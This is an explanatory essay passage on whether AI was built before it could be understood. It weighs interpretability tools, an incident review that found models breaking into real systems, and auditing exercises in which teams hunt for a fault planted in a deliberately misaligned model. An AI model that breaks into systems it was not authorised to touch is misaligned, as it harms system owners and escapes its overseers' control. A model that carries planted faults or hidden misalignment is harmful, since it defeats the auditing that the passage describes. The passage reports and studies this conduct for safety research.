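It is unclear whether building AI systems before understanding them was a sound strategy or good luck, because nobody can observe what would have happened if developers had waited for interpretability. Some evidence supports building first, since the tools that translate internal activity into text are themselves language models, and AISI learned about motivated reasoning from a real failure that did no harm. But the tools became available only after the models were widely used, and a similar failure in a much more capable model might do harm.

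The record of incidents is also incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. It later discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. That was a thorough check of one company's records, but nobody has done the same for the whole industry. A rise in known incidents could mean that models are becoming more dangerous, or that people are using them more and looking harder for problems.

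Researchers can make smaller comparisons. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it, some of them with interpretability tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents with their tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it. Developers could run many such trials, assigning the tools at random, to measure how much they help people find faults in a finished model. But the trials could not show what would have happened if those tools had existed before the first powerful models, because companies might then have built different models, or built the same ones sooner.
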